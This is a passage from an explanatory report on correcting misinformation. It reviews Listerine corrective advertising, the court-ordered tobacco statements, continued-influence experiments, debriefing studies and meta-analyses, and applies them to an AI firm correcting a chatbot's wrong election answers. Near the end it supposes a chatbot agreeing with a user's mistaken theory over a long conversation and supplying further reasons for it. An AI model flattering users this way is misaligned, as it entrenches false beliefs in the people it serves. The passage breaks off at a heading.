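A correction might also make people doubt things that are true. For example, someone who learns that Listerine does not prevent colds might start to doubt that it kills germs, which it does. Gurol and Sotnick review conflicting results on this. In two experiments, by Mazis and Adkinson in 1976 and by Dyer and Kuehl in 1978, the correction weakened the belief that Listerine kills germs. In a third, by Mizerski, Allison and Calvert in 1980, it reduced the belief about colds without affecting the belief about germs or two others.

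Gurol and Sotnick tried to answer the question with 108 students, using the versions with the actor. They seem to be reporting another part of the experiment on company image, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They scored each true claim from 1 to 16, again by multiplying belief and importance. After the company's correction, the average score rose from 9.4 to 11.1 for preventing bad breath and from 5.7 to 9.1 for treating minor cuts. Neither score changed significantly among students who saw no correction. Gurol and Sotnick concluded that corrections do not harm true claims.

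This goes too far, because the actor had just told the students that Listerine was good for bad breath and minor cuts. The scores show that a correction can promote true claims that it mentions. Claims that the correction left out are a better test of whether doubt spreads, and there were only two. Belief in Listerine's pleasant taste did not change. Belief that more people gargle with Listerine in winter than with any other antiseptic fell slightly after the FTC's version, presumably because the claim hints at colds.

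Gurol and Sotnick suggest that the earlier experiments found harm because people connect killing germs with preventing colds. This is plausible, but it does not explain why Mizerski and colleagues found no change when they asked about germs. In Gurol and Sotnick's own study, it may have helped that the actor said Listerine kills germs but not viruses, which gives people a reason to stop believing that it prevents colds while still believing that it kills germs. The students' belief that Listerine is an antiseptic rose slightly after both versions, although the change after the company's version was not quite significant.

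Voting rules are closely connected in the same way. A voter who learns that a chatbot gave her the wrong registration deadline may reasonably wonder whether it was right about her polling place. Some extra doubt would be healthy, since the chatbot may well have made other mistakes. But if the firm knows the rest of the answer was correct, telling her so and explaining what went wrong would probably help.

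### Matching the correction to the original claim

A correction can repeat the false claim almost word for word and add "not," or it can differ substantially from the original message. Johar and Roggeveen (2007) compared the two approaches in *Changing False Beliefs from Repeated Advertising* and found that which one works better depends on the outcome measured.

In the first experiment, 90 students read advertising claims in three sessions within about half an hour. One group saw a direct claim twice, such as "Avis offers collision damage insurance." A second group twice read that all car rental companies offer this insurance and that Avis is a car rental company, which together imply the same claim. A third group saw only unrelated claims. In the last session, some students in each group read that Avis does not offer the insurance. They rated, on seven-point scales, how true this was and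 whether they had seen the opposite before.

| What students had seen before | Belief in the refutation | Memory of having seen the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated claims only | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| The claim, implied | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| The claim, stated directly | 2.4 | 5.9 |

Students were most skeptical of the refutation when its wording closely matched the claim it contradicted. But in the second experiment, Johar and Roggeveen measured belief in the original claim and found that it fell more when the refuted claim had been stated directly than when it had been implied. They think a closely matched refutation reminds people of the original claim, which makes them suspicious of the refutation but also lets them revise what they had believed. Without that reminder, people can accept the refutation and never connect it with the belief it should replace.

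The third experiment supports this explanation. When the refutation of an implied claim included a logo that helped people remember the original, belief in the original fell. But when the refutation had several reminders, the advantage could disappear, perhaps because it looked so much like the original that people did not take in its meaning.

Asking people whether they believe or understood a correction is therefore a poor way to find out whether it worked. The companies and experts in the Doan's case tested their corrections mainly by checking how many people took in the message. The commercials had also implied, rather than stated, that the pills worked better. If Johar and Roggeveen are right, customers might have accepted the correction on the package while keeping the impression the commercials had given them.

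Their work also casts some doubt on the court's decision to remove "Contrary to prior advertising" from the Listerine correction. The phrase might have reminded viewers which belief to revise, as well as attracting their attention. The real commercial did well without it in the laboratory comparison, but the students had just watched an old commercial about colds and needed no reminder, so the comparison cannot settle whether the phrase would have served as one.

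These were small experiments on students who had known the claims for only minutes, so the results are weak evidence about beliefs as old as the one about Listerine. They apply better to someone who has read a chatbot's answer once or twice. A firm that kept the answer could quote the incorrect sentence and put the correct one next to it. A general notice that some election answers contained errors would help the voter much less in remembering which of her beliefs had come from the chatbot.

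## What did the court-ordered tobacco statements achieve?

In 2006 a federal judge ordered the major American cigarette companies to correct what they had told the public about smoking. The first corrections appeared in 2017, after appeals had removed the admission that the companies had deceived anyone. About 40% of adults and half of smokers remembered seeing one in the first six months. A study that followed the same people through part of the campaign found no change in their beliefs, although it could have missed a small one. Later corrections on cigarette packs and in shops were better aimed at smokers, but there is no good evidence that they changed beliefs either.

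### How the appeals changed the statements

The Justice Department sued Philip Morris and eight other cigarette makers in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law best known for its use against organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers for more than 50 years. She ordered corrective statements on five topics:

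- the diseases that smoking causes
- the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine
- the lack of any significant health benefit from "light" and "low tar" cigarettes
- the companies' manipulation of cigarette design to deliver more nicotine
- the dangers of secondhand smoke

The companies had to publish these in newspapers, on television, on their websites, on shop displays and in leaflets attached to cigarette packs.

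RICO was an awkward basis for correcting beliefs because it only lets courts "prevent and restrain" future violations. The FTC's two-part test, by contrast, is about whether advertising created a false belief that will linger. In 2009 the appeals court approved the corrective statements on the narrow ground that a company that has to publish the truth about cigarettes will find it harder to lie about them at the same time. Because RICO remedies must address future violations, the court held that the companies could not be made to pay for a program to help smokers quit. It also set aside the shop displays.

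Kessler settled the wording in 2012. Each statement began with an announcement that a federal court had ruled that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public" about the topic and had ordered them to make the statement. The words "Here is the truth" and a list of facts followed. The companies appealed, and Judge Tatel (2015), in *USA v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*, struck out the announcement of deception because it revealed nothing about cigarettes. Tatel accepted that the announcement might be the best way to cure misconceptions and might well have been proper in an FTC case, but RICO did not permit remedies with that aim.

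Kessler's next version said only that a court had ordered the statement, and then "Here is the truth." The companies appealed again. Judge Sentelle (2017), in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, removed "Here is the truth" because it suggested past misconduct when it appeared next to the mention of a court order. Sentelle relied on the Listerine decision, in which the same court had cut "Contrary to prior advertising" for similar reasons.

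The appeals left the facts in the statements almost intact. *The RICO Verdict and Corrective Statements*, by Matheny, Stevens and colleagues, reproduces the final text, which still says that the companies intentionally designed cigarettes to make them more addictive. That statement remained because the companies had not objected to the topic in their earlier appeal. As with Listerine, the appeals left a correction that did not retract the earlier claims, so a reader would learn that the companies made cigarettes addictive on purpose, but not that they had spent decades denying it.

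The lost wording might have helped. The National Cancer Institute tested possible versions in 2010 and 2011 and concluded in its report that an introduction like Kessler's would help protect people against future misinformation. *An Important Moment in Tobacco Control* (Croyle and Bloch, 2017) notes that the court did not rely on the report. In a later experiment by Lee and colleagues, the published statements made smokers more inclined to quit, and versions that added testimonials and an account of the industry's deception did so even more. It is hard to know how much of the extra effect came from the testimonials.

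### Newspapers and television

The statements began running as full-page newspaper advertisements on November 26, 2017, and as prime-time television spots the next day. The newspaper advertisements ended the following spring, and the television spots ran for a year.

*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 3,484 adults from early 2018. Among all adults, 40.6% said that in the past six months they had seen newspaper or television messages about a court ordering tobacco companies to make statements on the dangers of smoking. Among smokers, 50.5% said so. By comparison, the government's "Tips from Former Smokers" campaign had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

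Blake, Willis and Kaufman (2019), in *Population prevalence and predictors of self-reported exposure*, found that 34.7% of adults recalled the statement on health effects, but only 11.4% recalled the one on cigarette design, which probably contained the most new information.

*Fewer than half of U.S. adults exposed to court-ordered anti-smoking advertisements* (2019), from the researchers' own institution, MD Anderson, emphasized that recall was lowest in groups the industry had targeted. Recall was 34.5% among people with no education beyond high school, 37.4% among adults under 35 and 37.5% among people with household incomes under $35,000. Among Hispanic smokers it was 42.2%, compared with 51.7% among white smokers. Only the education gap is well supported, because age, income and ethnicity made no statistically significant difference after the researchers adjusted for people's other characteristics.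 The figure for Hispanic smokers also comes from only 53 people.

Television ratings can help check these memories. *Broadcast reach and self-reported exposure to court-ordered corrective statements on cigarette harms*, by Timberlake and Pechmann, used gross rating points, which multiply the percentage of households that could have seen an advertisement by how often they could have seen it. By the end of April 2018, the companies had spent $15.3 million on 111 television spots, which earned 152 points. That is about one and a half chances per television household to see a statement in five months.

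To separate reach (the share of people who see a correction) from frequency, Timberlake and Pechmann averaged the ratings for each of the 32 programs that carried the spots, then added the averages. They estimated that 43.5% of households could have seen a statement, about 3.5 times each, or 0.68 times a month. This method is rough because it double-counts households that watched two of the programs but also ignores that different households watch different episodes. The estimate of total exposure is more reliable, and it is low. For antismoking advertising, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends 10 to 12 exposures in four months, about four times the rate estimated even for the households that could have seen a statement.

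The campaign did not spread far by word of mouth either. In *Exposure and reach of the US court-mandated corrective statements advertising campaign*, Kostygina, Szczypka and colleagues (2019) found only 13,846 tweets about the campaign from November 2017 to January 2018. About 60% appeared in the first week, and most came from institutional or commercial accounts, including news organizations.

The ratings estimate of 43.5% is close to the 40.6% of adults who recalled a statement, but recall should probably have been lower, because people miss or forget many of the advertisements that appear on their screens. Some of those who answered yes had probably read about the court order in the news or were guessing.

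### Cigarette packs and shop displays

The companies had to put the statements on their websites by June 2018 and on cigarette packs by November 2018. The packs carried them for two weeks at a time, three times a year, until November 2020. The dispute over shop displays lasted much longer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the parties reached an agreement with retailers in May 2022, and the court approved it that December. The terms required signs in nearly 200,000 stores from October 2023 through June 2025, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* (2022).

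| Survey | Where the statements had appeared | Adults who recalled one | Smokers who recalled one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Newspapers and television | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Early 2019 | The same, plus websites and packs | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| 2024 | Shop displays only | 36.5% | 52.9% |

Between 2018 and 2019, recall rose among smokers and stayed at 39% among everyone else. One would expect this if the packs caused the rise, since smokers handle them every day. But the 2019 survey question covered the past 12 months instead of six, and it mentioned websites and packs. Recall among smokers also seems to have been rising before the packs changed, from 46.6% of those who returned the 2018 survey in February to 78.3% of those who returned it in April or May (although the later group had only 48 smokers). Timberlake and Pechmann think the packs and websites probably contributed, but they could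 not separate their effect from other causes. Smokers also recalled no more of the five topics in 2019 than in 2018, even though the websites showed all five together.

The figures for shops come from *Point-of-sale, court-ordered, cigarette-related corrective statements* (2026), which used a survey of 7,278 adults. The signs reached about the same share of smokers as the newspapers and television had, and somewhat fewer other people. They differed mainly in timing, because a sign in a shop can reach a smoker as she decides whether to buy, and again on her next visit, whether or not she watches network television. Exposure was fairly even across social groups, so the signs seem to have avoided most of the education gap.

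Of the people who had seen the signs, 53.6% trusted the information and 49.3% supported the court's order. About a quarter (26.5%) thought about friends or relatives who smoke, but only 7.9% wanted to look for more information. Among smokers who had seen the signs, 41.1% said they had thought about quitting, or about 22% of all smokers. Many of them would have thought about it anyway, since 60% of smokers in the 2019 survey said they were seriously considering quitting within six months.

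The closest chatbot equivalent of a shop display is a notice that appears when someone next opens the chatbot. This should work well for daily users, as shop displays do for people who buy cigarettes several times a week. It would come too late for the Nevada voter if she did not open the chatbot again until after Election Day.

### Effects on beliefs

Berry, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of Corrective Advertising*, questioned the same 470 smokers and nonsmokers before and during the campaign. They found no significant effect on the beliefs the statements addressed. Simpson and Burton (2022), in *The Lingering Effects of Misinformation*, date the two rounds to November 2017 and June 2018. Only 20% of participants reported seeing a statement, and even their beliefs did not change.

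This is the best evidence on whether the real campaign worked, and it is discouraging but limited. One-fifth of 470 is about 94 people, too few to detect a small effect. Many participants already held the correct beliefs and so had little room to improve, except on secondhand smoke, whose dangers smokers tended to underestimate. The study also ended before the statements reached cigarette packs, so it did not test whether the pack statements worked better.

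An experiment in which people read the statements much more closely also found only small changes, though it measured political attitudes instead of health beliefs. In May 2017, Matheny and colleagues had 2,010 adults read all five statements and answer questions about tobacco policy. A randomly chosen half answered the questions before reading. Reading first produced statistically significant shifts in 4 of 19 attitudes, including trust in tobacco lobbyists, when about one would be expected by chance. It did not significantly change either overall score. Participants had also read the court's findings of fraud, which the appeals had kept out of the advertisements, so the published statements alone might have had even less effect.

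### Effects on quitting

*Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020) reported a more hopeful result from the 2019 survey, based on answers from 5,309 adults, 610 of whom smoked. Among smokers who recalled none of the statements, 53.0% were seriously considering quitting within six months, compared with 55.6% of those who recalled one topic and 65.8% of those who recalled several. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of intending to quit were 2.19 times as high for smokers who recalled several topics as for those who recalled none (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.34). Recalling one topic made no significant difference.

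These figures do not show that the statements made anyone want to quit. The researchers asked each person about messages and intentions at the same time, so they could not establish which came first. A smoker who already wants to quit is more likely to notice an antismoking message and remember it months later. Something else could also cause both. For example, a smoker whose father has just been diagnosed with lung cancer may start planning to quit and reading the leaflets on her cigarette packs. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot infer causes. They also calculate that almost 4 million smokers could have an intention to quit associated with seeing several messages, but that is not an estimate of how many the statements could persuade.

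They found no significant link between recalling the statements and having tried to quit, and concluded that the campaign had not changed behavior. That conclusion is also too strong. The survey asked about quit attempts and messages over the same 12 months, so some people must have tried to quit before they saw a statement. The estimate was also imprecise. Among smokers who recalled several topics, the odds of a quit attempt could have been anywhere from 31% lower to 152% higher.

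### What the delay cost

The companies' appeals delayed the first statements by 11 years and the shop displays by 17. By the time the statements appeared, part of the audience had stopped using the newspapers and network television that Kessler had chosen in 2006. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* notes how much the media had changed by 2017. Simpson and Burton point out that fewer than a third of young adults were watching television through cable or satellite, and that the streaming services most of them preferred would not have carried the spots.

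The public had also learned some of the facts from other sources. When Tangari and colleagues tested draft statements in 2010, they improved people's knowledge of every topic except addictiveness, partly because most participants already knew that smoking is addictive. The companies still devoted more than a fifth of their early television spots to it. Similarly, Congress banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" from cigarette marketing in 2009, so the correction of those claims came years after the companies had to stop making them. (It was still useful, since the same cigarettes remained on sale. Altria had told buyers of Marlboro Lights that only the package was changing.)

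For other beliefs, the delay wasted a better opportunity. In a 2011 experiment by Smith and colleagues, about two-thirds of participants did not know that secondhand smoke is linked to heart disease. Reading a draft statement improved their knowledge, but for less than a week, so people would have needed to see it repeatedly. Delay may also make a false belief harder to correct, and people keep acting on the belief in the meantime. At the statements' figure of 1,200 deaths a day, smoking killed about 4.9 million Americans between Kessler's ruling and the first advertisement. Most of them had probably smoked for decades, so an earlier correction might have saved only a small fraction, though even one in a thousand would be almost 5,000 people.

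## Why do retracted claims go on influencing people, and which corrections work best?

A correction usually weakens a false claim's influence without ending it. People can remember that a source withdrew a claim and still rely on the claim when they think about related questions. This seems to happen partly because a bare retraction leaves a gap in their understanding of what happened, and partly because they recall the claim more easily than the retraction. Corrections that supply the true account tend to work better than bare denials, and sending them early and repeating them probably helps. Repeating a false claim to correct it now looks safe in most cases and often useful, though psychologists once warned against it.

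### The warehouse fire

Most research on the continued influence effect uses some version of one experiment. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert had 81 University of Michigan students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The sixth message said that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. The thirteenth said that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and then answered questions. Some questions were about facts in the messages, and others required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or the toxic fumes. A student who had fully absorbed the retraction would have little reason to mention paint or gas.

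There were four groups, and the researchers counted how many of each student's answers fitted each explanation of the fire.

| What the students read | Answers consistent with paint and gas | Answers consistent with arson |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, never retracted | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| The claim, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| The claim, then a retraction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

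The retraction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students in that group could recall it. Adding evidence of arson, in the form of gasoline-soaked rags, made a large difference. The bottom row shows how often students mentioned careless storage without having read the claim. It is an imperfect baseline for the second group because the students in the bottom row could blame arson instead.

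A claim seems to persist when it explains something. Simply mentioning paint and gas did not have the same effect in the paper's other experiment, where some students read about them only as stock in a store across the street. Of these students, 80% remembered the detail, but they averaged 1.13 answers about such materials, compared with 3.40 for students who had read the claim about the closet and its retraction.

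A retracted claim can keep influencing people who no longer say they believe it. When the researchers asked the 61 students in that experiment directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% blamed the paint and gas. The claim mostly affected their answers to indirect questions. *Explicit Warnings Reduce But Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation in Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) gives the example of someone who argues that an insurer may refuse to pay because of negligence. Similarly, an Arizona voter who has read a correction might give the right deadline for fixing her ballot signature if asked, but still plan her week around the wrong one.

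The early experiments probably exaggerate the effect. *I know it's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated a version of the study with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. People who had read the claim and its retraction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to the answers that implicated the paint and gas. People who had never read the claim still gave those answers 15.8 points, about a quarter of the total, which shows why a control group is necessary. The gap between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in Johnson and Seifert's fuller 1994 study. With so few participants, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

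A bare retraction also did better in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018). The researchers gave the original story to 78 Americans online, and the retraction clearly reduced mentions of the paint and gas. Adding the evidence of arson brought no clear further benefit, although the experiment was too small to rule one out. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which Laurent and colleagues suspect made them take in the correction more fully.

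### Why the claim persists

One explanation is that a retraction leaves a gap in people's understanding. As people read about an event, they build a mental model of how its parts fit together. The paint and gas explain the fumes, the explosions and the heat of the fire. If the closet was empty, all of these need a new explanation, and people may prefer a doubtful one to none. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) calls this the model-updating account, because it holds that people fail to update their mental model completely.

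Another explanation is that people store both the claim and the retraction but do not always retrieve both. The claim comes to mind automatically, whereas remembering that it was false takes effort. Some psychologists compare the retraction to a "not true" tag that people attach to the claim in memory. Someone who is tired or distracted may retrieve the claim without the tag.

The high recall of the retraction in the warehouse experiment does not rule this out, because a direct question about the retraction is a stronger reminder of it than a question about toxic fumes. Students who had read about arson recalled the retraction less often than those who had not (75% versus 95%) but relied on the false claim much less. If failure to recall the retraction were the whole problem, they should have relied on the false claim more. This comparison is a better clue than the high recall, but each group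 had only about 20 students.

Hey and colleagues tested the two accounts more directly. Their 435 participants read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish. The report first blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source just before reading the statement, and others only afterward. The researchers also asked participants how they understood the situation after each statement.

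When participants knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser made the accusation more influential and a credible retractor made it less influential. Participants' understanding of the situation as it developed accounted for all of the first effect and part of the second. When they learned about the sources afterward, but before their final judgments, credibility made no difference. If continued influence were purely a retrieval problem, this late information should still have helped them decide which statement to trust. The result strongly favors the model-updating account, although Hey and colleagues found some effects that it cannot explain on its own.

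The same problem may arise when an AI firm tells a user only that yesterday's answer came from an unreliable system. She learns this after building the answer into her plans, and doubting the chatbot may not undo the answer's influence. The comparison is loose, because a message about a chatbot's specific error is stronger than news that a stranger is a blogger. But it is a reason to say what was wrong with the answer as well as where it came from.

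The gap account also suggests that some false claims should be easier to correct than others. *Did he or didn't he?*, a 2025 study of retracted accusations, notes that retracted claims influence impressions of people much less consistently than explanations of events. This may be because the accusation in these experiments often has little connection to the other things participants read about the person. A wrong voter registration deadline doesn't explain much either, so replacing it with the right one may leave no gap.

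### False beliefs after a debriefing

Psychologists sometimes deceive the participants in their experiments, and they have an ethical duty to undo any false beliefs they caused. This debriefing is unusually close to what an AI firm could do, because the researcher caused the false belief, has a record of what each person read, and can speak to each of them directly.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, found that an ordinary debriefing could fail to correct a false belief. In two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, they told participants that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that these results had been chosen at random in advance. Participants went on thinking that they were good or bad at the task, and people who had watched them went on thinking the same about them. Psychologists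 call it belief perseverance when a belief outlives the evidence that produced it. One likely reason is that participants had thought of their own explanations for doing well or badly, and these still seemed true after they learned that the feedback was fake.

A more thorough debriefing, which Ross and colleagues called process debriefing, generally eliminated participants' mistaken views of themselves. In this version, the researchers also explained how first impressions can survive after people learn that the evidence for them was false.

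Many researchers still use weaker debriefings. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested the kind that most American universities require, which often comes at the end of a survey and is vague about what was false. In one experiment, misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy 14.3 percentage points above that of a group that read something harmless. Among people who also received a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points above that group's. The debriefing may have removed about 40% of the effect, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Standard debriefings worked more consistently in another experiment on nonpolitical myths, such as that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

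Clayton and colleagues then designed a better debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check soon after the false content and had to click a button to affirm that they knew it was false. In two experiments with a total of 4,772 people, this improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. Some of this very large improvement may not be real, because participants who have just affirmed that a claim is false may feel obliged to give a consistent answer a moment later. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how sincere or lasting the changes were. They also tested the fact-check and the button together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

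*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) offers better evidence on how long the effects of a debriefing last. Participants, mostly Irish readers of a news website, saw two of four invented stories about COVID-19, then saw the same stories again with an explanation of why each was false. A week later, 1,547 of them rated all four stories for truthfulness from 0 to 100. The corrected stories scored 18.9 and the stories that were new to them scored 22.1, so there was no sign that the corrected stories had regained an advantage. The study had no group that went without a debriefing, because Greene and Murphy did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Fewer than half of the original participants took part in the follow-up, and those who did may have been more attentive than the rest.

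Debriefing worked less well on one invented story, which said that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had previously worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data. After a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, 21.6% of participants still said they believed it, compared with 4.7% to 7.3% for the other three stories. About half of those who still believed the app story also said they remembered it happening. It had also been the most convincing of the four at the start.

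Debriefing can even remove a false belief about a person's own life. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants came to believe that an event researchers had made up had happened to them. That share fell to 6.8% immediately after a debriefing and was 8% three days later. False memories faded more slowly than false beliefs, so some people seem to have kept remembering the event for a while after they stopped believing it had happened.

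These studies are fairly encouraging for an AI firm that corrects a practical error. Few people have a political reason to defend a wrong deadline, so it is more like the toilet myth than a claim about vaccines. The main difference is that a chatbot user may never open the message, whereas study participants have agreed to read what the researchers show them.

### How much corrections achieve on average

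Researchers measure corrections in two ways. Comparing corrected people with people who read the false claim but no correction shows how much the correction reduced the claim's influence. Comparing them with people who never read the claim shows how much influence remains. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give very different averages. The table expresses these in standard deviations (d).

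| Meta-analysis | What corrections achieved | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) | (did not report this in its main result) | 0.10 |
| Chan and Albarracin (2023), science claims only | 0.39 | 0.34 |

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples totalling 6,878 people. The false claims had effects of 2.41 to 3.08, and corrections seem to have undone very roughly half of that effect. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies totalling 6,527 people. It reported a correlation of r = −.05 (equivalent to a d of about 0.10), which was only just statistically significant. By that estimate, very little of a false claim's influence remains after a typical correction.

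The estimates of how much influence remains after a correction therefore differ about tenfold. The three meta-analyses covered different experiments, and researchers can control a story about a fictional fire much more easily than a belief about vaccines. All three found that corrections leave some influence on average, but none of them lets a firm predict how much of a particular false belief its correction will remove.

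In the third meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin (2023) concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were "on average, not successful." After they fixed some errors in their data, their main figure was d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. An AI firm could take this as a reason not to issue corrections. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) replied that the figure combined two quantities that measure different things.

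Simmons (2025) made the same criticism in *Meaningless Means #4*, on the research methods blog Data Colada. Suppose someone wants to lose ten pounds and loses five on a diet. It would be a mistake to average the five pounds lost (+5) with the five-pound shortfall (−5) and conclude that the diet did nothing. Simmons argues that the meta-analysis did essentially this with corrections.

To see what the combined figure means, suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 20 out of 100 before reading it and 60 after. They then read one of four corrections.

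| Belief after the correction | What it achieved | What it left behind | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +40 | 0 | +20 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 50 | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 | −20 |

The correction that undid half the damage has an average of zero, and the one that did nothing scores −20. So if corrections of science claims remove about half of the false belief, the combined figure should be close to zero. The separate figures of 0.39 and 0.34 suggest that they do remove roughly half. Simmons used a different statistical model and got 0.48 and 0.39. He also notes that the combined figure is above zero largely because the data contained more measurements of what corrections achieved than of what they left behind. The combined figure therefore depends partly on which kind of experiment researchers happened to run.

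In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their method of combining measures of correction and misinformation persistence. They say they never claimed corrections had no effect, and that zero was supposed to mean "as much correction as misinformation persistence." They mainly wanted to find out what makes corrections more or less successful, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities, so they combined the two to use all the data. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that fail, and researchers who study persistence may not publish cases where little persists. Combining the two made the results look more balanced.

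Publication bias is a serious concern, since it suggests that both 0.39 and 0.34 are too high. But balancing two biases does not make the combined figure a measure of whether corrections help. The reply also says that a negative figure would signal a backfire, but in the third row of the example, the correction scored −10 even though belief fell by ten points. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and reproduced its main results, but this does not settle the dispute over what the figure means.

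The two sides also disagree about how many papers have misread the average. Butler and colleagues thought that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin reread the same papers and counted six. In an earlier response to Simmons, they agreed that nobody should read the average as showing that corrections of science claims don't work. So it is largely settled that corrections of science claims help, though apparently less than corrections in other areas. Simmons would ignore even the separate averages, because the underlying studies are too different for any average to mean much.

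### What makes a correction work better

Much of the evidence on how to design corrections comes from comparing experiments in a meta-analysis. This evidence is weaker than that from an experiment that varies one feature, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

The best-known advice is to replace the false claim with an alternative explanation. This follows from the gap account and the warehouse experiment, although Connor Desai and Reimers could not confirm the extra benefit. Hey and colleagues note that an alternative explanation often reduces the claim's continued influence without eliminating it. For a practical error, such as the Nevada voter's, the replacement is the correct answer.

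More detail also seems to help. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from 2025, concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reviews evidence that longer refutations do better than short ones. But in one study of myths and facts, described by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky on the website Shaping Tomorrow's World, brief and detailed explanations had much the same effect. People may also stop reading a detailed message before they reach the right answer, so a firm should probably put the answer first and the explanation after it.

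Otherwise, the arrangement of a correction seems to matter little. Some communication experts recommend a "truth sandwich," which puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared this with giving the false claim first and then the facts, in two experiments with 1,046 people. Both formats were highly effective, and the sandwich was no better. The title of *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) states a similar conclusion.

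#### Who should send it

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim. This agrees with the Listerine experiment, where the company's version of the correction worked at least as well as the FTC's.

However, people also need to trust whoever makes the correction. In the waterworks experiment, retractions from journalists worked better than those from bloggers when participants knew the source in advance. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* also found that people believed a correction more when its source had expertise and integrity. An AI firm is the original source, but it has just shown that its product makes mistakes. It could probably get some of both advantages by sending the correction itself and linking to the state election office for the right date.

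#### Time and repetition

According to Walter and Tukachinsky, corrections are less effective when time has passed since the false claim. This is another reason for a firm to act quickly, but speed alone is not enough. When Clayton and colleagues moved an ordinary debriefing closer to the false content without otherwise improving it, it worked for Democrats but not for participants as a whole.

Corrections also work less well when people have seen the claim several times. Repetition makes statements seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 studies of this effect with 31,184 participants. An Arizona voter who got the same outdated deadline from two chatbots might therefore need more persuading than someone who had asked only one.

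A correction also has to overcome whatever made the false claim believable. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the claim had come from a credible source and more effective when they fitted the audience's worldview. The first finding is a problem for AI firms, because people tend to trust AI systems before they have any evidence of their accuracy. Worldview should matter little when correcting a registration deadline, but quite a lot when correcting myths about stolen elections.

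#### When people have argued for the claim

Chan, Jones and colleagues found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim. Something similar may have happened in the experiments by Ross and colleagues. A correction that removes the original evidence leaves in place any reasons people have come up with themselves.

If a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken theory over a long conversation, she may well build an argument for the theory, and the chatbot may supply more reasons. She would have no cause to do this if it had only told her the wrong date. Once she has such an argument, telling her that the chatbot should not have agreed would not be enough. The correction would have to address each reason, and it might help to explain, as in process debriefing, that a belief can still feel well founded after its support has gone.

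Advance warnings can also help if they are specific enough. In an experiment Lewandowsky reports, a warning that described the continued influence effect reduced reliance on a retracted claim about as much as an alternative explanation did. But Greene and Murphy's general posters about misinformation had no consistent effect on whether people could tell true stories from false ones. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is much closer to those posters than to the specific warning.

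#### How corrections fade

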